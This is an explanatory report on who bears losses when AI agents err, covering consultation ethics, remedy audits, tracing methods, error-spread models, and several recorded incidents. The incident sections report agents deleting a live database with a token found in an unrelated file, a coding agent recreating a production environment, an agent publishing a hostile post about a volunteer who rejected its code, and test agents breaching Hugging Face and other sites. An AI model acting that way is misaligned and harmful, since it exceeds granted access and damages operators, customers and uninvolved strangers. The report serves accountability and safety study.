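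None of the four rules mentions consultation, and the wholesaler could in principle work out alone whether the arrangement benefits the patients. But it doesn't know how many days they can manage without a delivery, and it has a financial interest in concluding that they benefit. Consulting the people at risk, or someone who speaks for them, would help with both problems. This supports a claim to be heard before the decision but not a veto, because the wholesaler can take a patient's information and interests into account without letting any one patient stop the project.

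### Consent, consultation, notice, challenge and compensation

People who say that those affected should "have a say" may mean different things. Consent gives each person the power to refuse. Consultation lets people speak before the decision and obliges the operator to consider what they say, but the operator still decides. Notice means only that people are told that the agent is in use, or that it has made a mistake affecting them. A route to challenge lets a person dispute what the agent did and have the case reviewed by someone who can correct it. Compensation makes up for a loss, in money or in kind.

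An operator can give third parties notice, influence or compensation without giving them the other two. A line about the agent on every delivery note would give the pharmacies notice but no influence. A refund for a late delivery would compensate a pharmacy even if nobody had consulted it. Notice makes influence and compensation easier to get, because people rarely challenge a decision or claim for a loss if they don't know who caused it.

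Requiring everyone's consent would halt ordinary life. Hansson points out that any resident could then forbid anyone else to drive in the town, and any neighbour could forbid a coal fire. A right against risk seems to lead to the same result even without a consent rule, because nearly everything people do slightly endangers someone. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, considers two defences of such a right against this objection. One is that only risks above some threshold violate the right. The other is that people may infringe it if they compensate those they expose. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the objection seems fatal unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

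A threshold for acceptable risk is especially hard to set when many firms use the same software. The chance that one wholesaler's agent drops an order may look negligible, but the chance that it happens to at least one of 1,000 wholesalers using that agent is much higher. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) proposes looking beyond probability to whether harm would be a normal result of the action. This might help with a driver who takes ordinary care, but it is less clear what counts as normal for an agent that a firm installed last month.

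Another, more practical objection is that the wholesaler never consulted patients when it hired a purchasing clerk, and clerks forget orders too. If the agent drops orders no more often than the clerk did, and staff notice the gaps just as quickly, patients are no worse off, and it is hard to see why they should have a new claim. The case for consultation is much stronger when the agent increases patients' exposure, such as when the wholesaler lets it order 20 medicines together instead of one.

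Consultation also gets harder as the number of people affected grows. The medicines wholesaler can call 40 pharmacies in a day or two, but a bank with five million customers would need more than 80,000 hours to spend one minute on the phone with each of them. The bank could instead consult representatives, such as a consumer group or a regulator. A patients' association could speak for people who will need the wholesaler's medicine in future, whom nobody can phone today. But representatives can be wrong about what people want, and a national association may not know about a remote pharmacy with a single supplier.

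An operator that cannot consult everyone might compensate the people it harms instead, but it would need to know who they are. Hansson gives the example of a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1.0% to 1.5%. About 15 of them fall ill, but ten would have fallen ill anyway, and nobody can tell which ten. A missed medicine could create the same problem. If 15 of the 500 patients go into hospital in a month when ten normally would, the wholesaler has probably harmed five people whom it cannot identify. It could pay all 15, or put the money into better care for all 500.

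Some losses are also beyond repair. Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, looks for a principle that would allow desirable progress but rule out the kind of large-scale risks that have ended in catastrophe. If reparability sets the limit, as the title suggests, the wholesaler may risk late deliveries much more freely than patients' lives, however much compensation it offers. That means settling on precautions before the agent starts work wherever money could not repair the harm.

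### What public documents reveal

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined how much outsiders can learn about the arrangements for correcting an agent's mistakes. They audited 46 research papers and 17 other public documents about AI agents, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They recorded whether a reader of each document could clearly see certain functions, including a route to challenge and recovery from mistakes. A feedback form counted as a route to challenge only if someone would review the complaint, and simply retrying the same task did not count as recovery.

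Forty of the documents clearly showed the tools through which an agent acts, and 37 clearly showed records of its actions. Only six clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action. Two clearly described a way to undo, repair or compensate for an effect on the outside world, and one clearly described a way to challenge a decision. That one was about designing AI so that people can contest its decisions, and it did not describe a working agent. Thirty documents clearly showed effects on third parties, but many of these did not clearly describe what the third parties could do about them.

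These figures do not show how many agents lack such arrangements. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents for their technical detail, and one person did the main coding with no second coder to check it. Many documents also received partial credit, 38 for recovery and 28 for a route to challenge. Companies may have controls that they don't publish, and a research paper on an agent's abilities is unlikely to describe a complaints procedure. The finding is still relevant to third parties because they have the least access to unpublished controls; a patient, for example, cannot use a complaints procedure that only the wholesaler's staff know about.

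Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each consequential action an identifier that an affected person can quote. If an agent cancels a family's flights, for example, a traveller who never dealt with the agent could use the identifier to find out who is responsible and ask for a correction. The traveller would see only the part of the record that concerns them, since opening the full log could expose other people's private data. Shi and DiFranzo also call for stronger checks before actions that are hard to undo.

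### Remedies under three market structures

Whether anyone corrects a mistake also depends on which firms control the tool chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm. In the medicines example, recourse would mean stopping the agent, repair would mean getting the missing tablets to the pharmacies, reparation would mean compensating the patients, and prevention would mean adding the clerk's check. A response must be possible, and the parties with the power to carry it out must agree to it or be pressured into it.

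Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that uses two AI products. One turns doctors' speech into patient records, and the other uses those records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update makes the speech product worse at recognising some medical terms spoken in certain accents. The sepsis estimates become less accurate, and doctors respond more slowly to some high-risk patients. Several hospitals drop the sepsis product, whose maker may not know that the speech product exists.

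Under vertical integration, one firm supplies the whole chain, from the records system to both AI products. It can trace and repair the fault without anyone else's cooperation. But it has little reason to admit the fault or pay for it, and it can blame how the hospital uses the system. The hospital cannot easily reject one product without replacing everything.

Under horizontal integration, one firm makes both AI products and a separate firm runs the records system. The records firm may notice that something changed after the update and press for a fix. But if the AI firm sells its products as a bundle, the hospital may be unable to drop one without dropping the other.

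In a free market with many small suppliers, the hospital can switch to another sepsis product, and competition encourages refunds and common standards. But if the new product reads the same faulty records, switching will not help. Legal claims are fairly straightforward when it is clear who caused what, but with many separate firms it is often impossible to tell.

Hopkins and colleagues reason from an invented case, so they don't show how often firms behave in these ways. Their comparison does suggest that a market structure that makes faults easier to repair may not make victims more likely to be compensated. In all three markets, patients are also in a weaker position than the hospital, which can withhold its business. A patient with sepsis has no contract with either AI firm and is unlikely to know which software the doctor relied on.

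### Tracing an agent to its owner

Third parties may not know whose agent harmed them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's website with requests. The company sees the traffic but not the account behind the agent. The firm that hosts the agent's model has logs linked to that account but doesn't see what the agent does on the website, so neither firm alone can trace the requests to the account.

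Chocron and colleagues propose a way to combine the two sets of evidence. The victim reports the problem to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. That body places distinctive text, such as an invented reference number, where the agent will read it, and notes the time. The agent passes the text to its model, and the model's host searches its logs from around that time for the text. A match identifies the account, and the host can then warn the operator or shut the agent down. In tests on working agents, this method almost always found the right account when the operator was not trying to hide.

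The method does not cover agents whose operators run the model on their own computers. It also requires the authorised body to place text where the agent will read it, so it suits an agent that keeps returning to a website better than one that causes harm once and stops. Even when the method identifies the account, contracts and the law determine whether its owner must pay.

Tracing would do little for the 500 patients. They never deal with the agent, and a dropped order leaves no message to trace and no action to tag with an identifier. A patient who wanted to know what happened would have to start with the pharmacist, who knows only that the tablets were missing from the delivery. The pharmacist could ask the wholesaler, whose staff would have to search the agent's logs for an order it never placed.

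## Who bore the loss in recorded agent failures

In four real incidents between December 2025 and July 2026, outsiders found out that an AI agent was involved, unlike the wholesaler's patients. At least part of the loss in these incidents can be traced to whoever bore it.

### The PocketOS database deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when a login failed to match. The agent found an access token (a password for software) in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at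 Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds. The backups seemed to have gone too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

PocketOS bore the first loss. The next morning, its customers, which were car rental firms, had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent Saturday helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS's newest customers had no account in the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

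PocketOS had chosen the agent, but Crane says he didn't know that the token he had created for managing web addresses could also delete data. He blames Railway for not offering tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that such tokens existed, but concedes that the company hadn't made it obvious which one to pick. The rental firms had agreed to buy software and had no part in these decisions. Crane says the people downstream "had no idea any of it was possible". The renters were one step further downstream than the firms, like the wholesaler's patients.

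The public learned of the deletion from Crane's post on X, which drew more than 6.8 million views (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). After reading the post, another Railway customer, sungkhum, asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether the company would change the arrangements that had made the loss worse. Railway's other customers had lost nothing, but some had presumably been relying on the same backups.

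Railway recovered PocketOS's data on Sunday, about 30 minutes after its chief executive and Crane got in touch, Leib reports. According to Abdelwahab, the backups had only looked unavailable in Railway's control panel. Railway has since made such deletions reversible for 48 hours. The recovery came too late for the people who had stood at a rental counter on Saturday. If Railway had found the backups on Friday evening, the firms might have opened the next day with their bookings intact, and the same mistake by the agent would have done much less harm.

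### Amazon's thirteen-hour outage

In mid-December 2025, a system that Amazon's cloud customers use was down for 13 hours, according to a *Financial Times* investigation summarised in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon rejects this account of the cause. It blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, quotes the company as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

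The two accounts can be reconciled. An engineer had overly broad permissions, and the agent used them to do something the company did not want. That is an agent failure even if a person made it possible, and customers lost the same service on either account. Amazon's comparison with other tools is relevant to whether agents cause more outages than people do, which is a separate question.

Amazon had to restore Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, and customers in one of the company's 39 regions couldn't use it until then. Amazon says that no other service went down and that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected its cloud business "entirely false".

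Amazon built Kiro and chose to use it, but there is no sign that it consulted the customers it had contracts with. Customers who found Cost Explorer down in December would have had no reason to suspect an agent. They learned of its role two months later, and only because four unnamed people talked to the newspaper. Amazon had written an internal report but never shared it publicly, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The company has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It has not mentioned compensating customers, who may not have asked for it.

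### An agent's attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free Python charting library. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement, and he rejected it. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

The first loss was to Shambaugh's reputation, and the technology site Ars Technica added to it by covering the story with quotations he had never written. He reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the site admitted AI had fabricated them. MJ Rathbun did not write the Ars Technica article, so this was a separate failure with a different user, but it would not have happened without the attack.

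Shambaugh also worried about who might find the attack later. He expected that a person who searched for his name would be confused but could ask him about it, and he wondered how another agent would interpret it (quoted in jmason.ie, 2026). If a firm used an agent to screen job applicants, for example, he might lose an interview without learning why.

Only the agent's operator had agreed to its use. In a later post, partly preserved on Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh reports that the operator came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The operator had switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. Each provider therefore has only part of the evidence a victim might need. The agent kept running for six days after it published the attack, and the operator did not explain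 why.

Outsiders found out easily, because the agent had published its attack on Shambaugh and he had a blog where he could answer. *Misaligned PRs* mentions that the agent later apologised. The apology may not reach everyone who read the attack, and nobody has measured how many of those readers believed the attack.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the agents gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were.

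Hugging Face bore the first loss. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. Its users were next, as the company advised them to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. It was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data, and promised to contact any affected parties directly.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services. OpenAI did not name the services publicly but said it would notify their owners. According to Quartz (2026), a source identified the cloud company Modal Labs as one of the services. The account belonged to a Modal customer, and Modal's own infrastructure was intact. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) links the system involved to the project behind the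 test the agents were taking.

OpenAI had decided to run the test, and none of these outsiders had agreed to take part. Hugging Face gave the first public warning and had reported an unknown attacker to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that OpenAI identified itself five days later. Forlini, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI's staff only began to see signs of what had happened on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. If so, a rule requiring operators to notify their victims would not have produced an earlier warning, because OpenAI did not know.

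Other OpenAI agents in training and testing also affected people. By late September the company had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The company started with cases where its models might have bypassed security controls, made a service unavailable or otherwise harmed a website. Some of the third parties were very small, such as a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, to which agents made close to 30 edits (Fortune, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after Reuters published the story. Agents also posted links to 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026).

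OpenAI has shut down the unreleased model involved in the July intrusion and had the users' images removed. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the intrusion the most severe it has identified. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that OpenAI was lucky the agents hit another AI company rather than ordinary people. Hugging Face had staff who could detect the intrusion, analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and publish the results, while a teacher who runs a wiki sees some odd edits and has to guess where they came from.

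### Losses by class of bearer

The table groups the reported losses by how whoever bore them was related to the operator. The other OpenAI incidents have their own row. Operators and users share a row because the users in these cases were mostly the operators' own staff.

| Case | Operator and users | Contract partners | Dependants of partners | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Lost the live database until Sunday | Rental firms lost bookings and rebuilt them by hand | Renters arrived to find no record of their booking | None reported |
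| Amazon | Had to restore the service | Cost Explorer customers in one region lost access | None reported | None reported |
| MJ Rathbun | None reported | None reported | None reported | Shambaugh suffered a public attack |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI investigated and shut down a model | None reported | None reported | Hugging Face, its users and the holders of four accounts elsewhere |
| Other OpenAI agents | OpenAI had to review past activity | ChatGPT users' images appeared online | None reported | Wiki owners and other website operators |

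Hugging Face and its users are counted among the strangers because the intrusion arose from OpenAI's test, not from any business with OpenAI. The PocketOS loss passed along a chain of contracts, from the software firm to the rental firms to the renters, so someone who knew the chain could have predicted it. Someone with a list of OpenAI's customers and suppliers could not have predicted that a teacher's chemistry wiki would be affected.

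### Who gets into the record

Nine of the table's 20 cells read "None reported", which is weak evidence that nobody in those classes lost anything. Each of these cases became public because somebody had a reason to talk and an audience. Crane had a following on X, and Shambaugh had a blog. The renters whose bookings disappeared are known only from Crane's account.

Many failures probably never become public. In *Poll*, the programmer Herb Sutter writes that he regularly hears from companies whose agents have unexpectedly deleted live data. According to The Express Tribune (2026), Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI, found 18 websites that OpenAI's agents had used without public disclosure, and he thinks there are almost certainly more. OpenAI says neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misaligned behaviour in training, testing or use, SiliconANGLE reports.

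This selection can distort how losses appear to be divided. Suppose that 100 failures hurt only operators and another 100 hurt only people downstream. If 20% of the first group and 2% of the second become public, the record will contain 20 cases of harm to operators and two of harm to others, and a reader would conclude that operators bear ten times as many of the losses. Public cases could also overstate harm to people downstream, because an operator can keep quiet about its own wasted money, while a stranger like Shambaugh has no business relationship to protect and good reason to complain. Nobody knows either reporting rate, so public cases can prove that a class of people sometimes bears the loss, but not how often.

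### Datasets that record the harmed party

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that has a field for affected stakeholders. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "business" and "consumers" in that field, so a researcher could pick out the incidents that reached consumers. But the entry doesn't separate PocketOS from the rental firms, or give the number of firms or renters affected. An AI system wrote the summary, and the entry lists the industry as real estate, apparently because PocketOS makes software for managing rentals.

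The monitor also has to choose which account of an incident to accept. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) notes Amazon's explanation but attributes the outage to the agent's malfunction. It also counts at least two outages, while Amazon admits one.

The AI Incident Database, another public collection, sorts organisations and people by their role in an incident. It lists PocketOS as the deployer and mentions disruption to its rental customers, again without a number.

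Cyera, a data security company, drew on both collections for its own count. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, including news stories and developer forum threads. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the data, pick out cases where an agent did damage and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, 188 of which involved no outside attacker.

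The figure of 188 is best read as a rough count. Halamish and Tokarev give two different definitions of it, harm without an attacker and cases that involved companies' live systems. Their three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a total of 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. They give no error rate for how they sorted the incidents. They also write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Railway and Crane had both reported a month earlier that the data had been recovered.

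Cyera also has a commercial interest in customers believing that such failures are common and mostly hidden. The website where Halamish and Tokarev published the count advertises products for data loss prevention and for securing agents. This doesn't make the cases false, and many of them come from public bug reports. Cyera found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp increase from December, which it attributes to the spread of coding agents. That is plausible, but people may also have become more likely to report such failures once they were in the news.

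Halamish and Tokarev sort cases by type of damage, not by victim, which is the main limitation in using their data to determine who bears the loss. Of the 137 cases with real-world damage, 65 involved deleted data or code, 30 disrupted a service or something physical, 23 silently corrupted records or results, and 19 cost money. They define that last group as money lost or wasted "on the user's side", so a customer's loss would not fit. They quote precise figures for operators, whose losses often appear on an invoice, unlike a renter's wasted Saturday morning. Three runaway agents each ran up a bill of $47,000, and another spent $4,200 in three hours.

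Restricting the count to business cases also leaves out some strangers who were harmed. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* describes an agent that removed another participant from a class while trying to move its user up the waiting list. A database of business cases would probably not include that participant's loss.

### When nobody reports any damage

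Amazon received no customer inquiries about its outage, which is some evidence that the loss was small. Cost Explorer only displays spending, so most customers could probably wait. But a customer who found it down might have tried again the next day instead of contacting Amazon. Someone whose cloud bill was running out of control that night might have spotted the problem hours late and never connected the delay to the outage. To measure the loss, Amazon would need to count the customers who tried to open Cost Explorer during the outage and ask some of them what they had needed it for. It has published the number of regions and services involved, but not the number of customers.

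Hugging Face distinguished more carefully between what it had checked and what it had not. It had verified that its published software was clean, had found no evidence of tampering with public models, and was still assessing the effects on customers and partners. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls such findings "bounded": even if investigators see no large data transfer in the logs they reviewed, some data may still have left by a route those logs didn't cover. The same caution applies to OpenAI's statement, reported by Fortune (2026), that it had seen no evidence of broader impact on the four other services.

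The medicines wholesaler could truthfully write "no reported damage" in an incident report after a dropped order even if patients had gone without their tablets. To find out, someone would have to call the ten pharmacies and ask how many prescriptions they had been unable to fill.

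## How an error spreads through connected agents and software

When an AI agent drops a pharmacy's order, the error passes through several programs, and perhaps other agents, before the pharmacy runs short. Any of them might catch the mistake or pass it on. The connections between them limit how far an error can spread, and whether it spreads that far depends on how each one handles the input it receives.

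### The dependency graph

A dependency graph shows which parts of a system use the output of which others. Each agent, program or service is a node, and an arrow runs from it to every node that uses its output. Suppose the wholesaler's stock database feeds its ordering agent and its website. The agent feeds the purchasing software and a cash-flow forecast, and the purchasing software feeds the manufacturer's order system.

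A node's descendants are all the nodes its links lead to, directly or through other nodes. The ordering agent has three: the purchasing software, the forecast and the manufacturer's system. The stock database has those three plus the agent and the website, so a wrong figure in the database could reach all five. A mistake by the agent cannot reach the website along these links. Each node is an ancestor of its descendants, so the database is an ancestor of all the other nodes.

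Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, use such a graph to decide which of a bank's agents to stop when one fails a test. Their rule blocks every agent that draws on a failed agent, directly or through other agents, even if it also draws on healthy ones. In a simulation with 17 agents and 15 links, they made the agent that directs share trading fail. The rule blocked six others, two of which also drew directly on a healthy agent, and left ten running. No language model ran in this simulation, and the result follows from the rule. Six is the number of agents that could receive bad output, and fewer may be misled by it.

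Blocking an agent can also do harm. If the wholesaler's stock database failed a check and the rule stopped the ordering agent, the stoppage would prevent wrong orders but also correct ones, including the order for the 500 patients' medicine. The wholesaler would need a clerk ready to order by hand.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also give each agent *j* a composite risk score:

composite score = R_j + 15 × (failed ancestors) + 5 × (blocked ancestors)

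R_j is the agent's own risk, from near zero to 38. It combines the most harm the agent could do, how freely it acts and how powerful its tools are. An agent that formats reports has an R_j of 4.8, but in the simulation it had one failed ancestor and two blocked ones, which raised its score to 29.8. An agent that calculates what the bank's trading partners owe used the failed agent's output directly but had no blocked ancestors, so its score rose less, from 18.2 to 33.2.

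The score therefore rises with an agent's depth in the chain of failures, whether or not the agent does anything important with the bad input. The weights of 15 and 5 were chosen rather than estimated. The manager of the business line provides the harm part of R_j and could easily consider only the bank's own losses.

### Blast radius weighted by traffic

Counting descendants treats them all alike. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, weight them instead. Their system, GuardedAct, checks repairs that a language model proposes for a failing online service, such as restarting a program. It first tries each repair on a simplified copy of the service and calculates the blast radius:

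B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)

The sum covers every service *s* within three links of the one that repair *a* changes. The traffic weight w(s) is the number of requests the service receives, scaled between 0 and 1. The degradation probability p(s | a) is the share of a simulated minute in which the service's slowest responses take over 50% longer than before or its error rate has risen by more than five percentage points. Cai and colleagues stop at three links because effects further away made up less than 2% of the degradation in a pilot study.

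GuardedAct then calculates how safely it could reverse the repair:

rollback confidence = 1 − (B ÷ B_max) × (1 − r)

B_max is the largest blast radius among the repairs under consideration, and *r* measures how easy that type of repair is to undo (0.1 for a restart). If the confidence is at least 0.6, GuardedAct carries out the repair without asking anyone.

Traffic is a poor measure of harm. Suppose GuardedAct is assessing two possible restarts. One would disrupt the busy product-search page on the wholesaler's website, and the other would disrupt a rarely used form on which pharmacists report urgent shortages. Disrupting the form could do more harm, even though it would affect less traffic.

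| Restart disrupts | Traffic weight | Degradation probability | Blast radius | Rollback confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product search | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.10 | A person reviews it |
| Shortage form | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.98 | It runs automatically |

The form scores low because few people use it, although those few may be trying to find medicine for a patient. An operator could replace traffic in the formula with an estimate of what people would lose, but it would first have to find out who depends on each service.

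Different weights would not help with an order that is missing a line, because GuardedAct checks only for slow responses and errors. The incomplete order moves through the purchasing software as quickly as a complete one and triggers no error message, so GuardedAct calculates every degradation probability, and therefore the blast radius, as zero.

GuardedAct does much better with the outages it was built for. On a test application with five kinds of fault, unchecked repairs degraded 25.6% of the services that had been healthy. GuardedAct reduced this to 5.2%, but it sent 35% of repairs to a person.

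Cai and colleagues assume that the graph is complete. The founder of PocketOS did not know that a token for managing web addresses could also delete stored data. A graph based on his knowledge would therefore have had no link from the coding agent to the live database, and the formula would have given the deletion a blast radius of zero.

### An error as a contagion

A false statement, unlike a slow service, can spread while everything appears to work, though agents may also reject it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this spread the way epidemiologists model an infection. It follows one false claim through a group of agents that exchange messages in rounds, and counts an agent as having adopted the claim if its output states or relies on it.

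The model has two rates. The transmission rate β is the chance that an agent which has adopted the claim passes it, in one round, to a given agent that reads its output. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round, for example because it checks a source. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t*, then:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − β × s_j(t))]

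The first term covers agents that already held the claim and kept it, and the second covers new adoptions. The product Π runs over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads, and gives the chance that none of them passes the claim on. If β is 0.37 and an agent reads two others that have both adopted the claim, its chance of adopting the claim in that round is 1 − 0.63², or about 60%.

While few agents have adopted the claim, its spread multiplies each round by roughly 1 − δ + βρ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the graph. The claim therefore grows at first if:

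βρ > δ

The spectral radius, ρ, measures how strongly a network multiplies whatever passes around it. The calculation starts by giving every agent the number 1. At each step, every agent's number becomes the sum of the previous numbers of the agents it reads. If five agents all read one another, each adds up four numbers, so the values go from 1 to 4 to 16 and ρ is 4. In less regular networks, ρ is the average growth factor over many steps. Formally, it is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents read which.

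For five fully connected agents, Xie and colleagues estimated a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025. That makes βρ equal to 1.48, about 59 times δ. If one agent starts with the claim, the full formula gives an average of 2.5 agents holding it after one round, 3.9 after two and 4.6 after three. Growth slows only because fewer agents are left without the claim. Better recovery alone could not meet the condition for the claim to fade, because δ would have to exceed 1.48 and a probability cannot exceed 1. With δ at 0.025, β would have to fall below 0.00625 to meet the condition.

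These estimates come from small experiments, with five agents, five rounds and 20 trials for each arrangement. The "claim" was a random codeword, and an agent counted as having adopted it if its output contained the codeword. The fitted β therefore measures how readily agents repeat a piece of text. They might repeat a false stock figure less readily than a codeword, or more readily because it looks like something they should pass on.

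### Where the threshold fails

Xie and colleagues fitted the same model to a hub that exchanges messages with four other agents, and to a one-way chain in which each agent reads only the one before it.

| Arrangement of five agents | Spectral radius ρ | β | δ | βρ | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All read one another | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| Hub and four others | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
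| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

The chain has a spectral radius of zero. Its first agent reads no other agent, so its number becomes 0 after one repetition, the second agent's after two, and every agent's after five. The condition βρ > δ can therefore never hold, which suggests that errors in a chain die out, but an error can still survive several hand-offs. If each agent has one chance to adopt the error and β is 0.92, the probability that it survives three hand-offs is 0.92³, or about 0.78.

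The mathematics is sound, but it concerns sustained growth, which requires a loop. In a chain, the error passes through each agent once and comes out at the end, which in the wholesaler's tool chain is where the manufacturer receives the order. Adding a single link back from the second agent to the first would raise the spectral radius from 0 to 1 and reverse the conclusion, even though the error would still reach the last agent by the same route. In the experiments, when each neighbouring pair in the chain had a 30% chance of a link back, the codeword ended up in 82% of agents, fewer than in the plain chain.

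Xie and colleagues report the chain's fit but don't discuss its zero radius. They call their indicator a heuristic, "not a deployment guarantee or calibrated risk predictor". The 0.92 also needs some caution, because their fitting method starts with adoption spread evenly over the five agents, although the codeword started with one. They got 0.92 by finding the value that best reproduces the curve rather than by counting successful hand-offs, so the 0.78 is an illustration.

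A method that follows each path suits a chain better. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) run the same task with and without an inserted error and measure how much each agent's input and output change, to estimate how strongly each agent responds to a changed input. They multiply these responses along each path from the error to the final answer, then add the results. For example, if an error can reach the last agent by two routes, and each route has two hand-offs that each pass on half of what they receive, the total is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. When agents go back and forth, each new turn counts as a new node. A finished run has a finite number of paths, so the sum needs no threshold.

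The method ranked situations fairly well by how susceptible they were to errors. Across six arrangements of agents and three models, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured spread (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the spread directly. Yu and colleagues caution that their scores measure the response to inserted errors, not the probability that a task will fail. The scores can still help an operator decide where to put a check. Giving retrieved evidence to the agent that the method selected raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and increased the amount of text processed by 16%.

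### When later agents correct errors

Besides copying or ignoring what they receive, agents sometimes improve it. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split the 1,250 answers into individual claims and scored each from 0 (supported) to 1 (unsupported), using reference facts and a language model as judge.

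In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, so the final answers contained less unsupported material. Factual accuracy slipped slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues also traced what happened to claims from one agent to the next:

| What the next agent did with a claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected it | 35.2% |
| Kept the error | 21.3% |
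| Weakened the error | 19.4% |
| Deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| Made the error worse | 7.3% |
| Spoiled or needlessly removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| Changed the claim in some other way | 1.6% |

The second hand-off corrected more claims than the first (38.6% against 31.8%) and made fewer worse. Part of this improvement may come from differences between the models used at each position, so it does not establish that longer chains are safer. GPT-5.3's average score is exactly that of the first agents, and LLaMA-3-70B's is exactly that of the third agents, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B last.

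A separate test with all six orders of the three models helps separate the two effects. The last model clearly matters, since chains that ended with LLaMA had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 had 0.326 and 0.338. But GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it answered first, so it did better after reading two other answers than alone. Some of the correction is therefore probably real. Jamshidi and colleagues also planned chains of five and seven agents, and chains with deliberately inserted errors, but report no results for them.

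The later agents were well placed to correct mistakes because they could see the original question and had probably learned about photosynthesis in training. A single agent that could look up documents was more accurate than the three-agent chain, which suggests that independent information may help more than another agent reading the output. The wholesaler's purchasing software has no independent information about how many tablets the pharmacies need. It receives a list of products and quantities, and nothing in that list would show that a medicine was missing.

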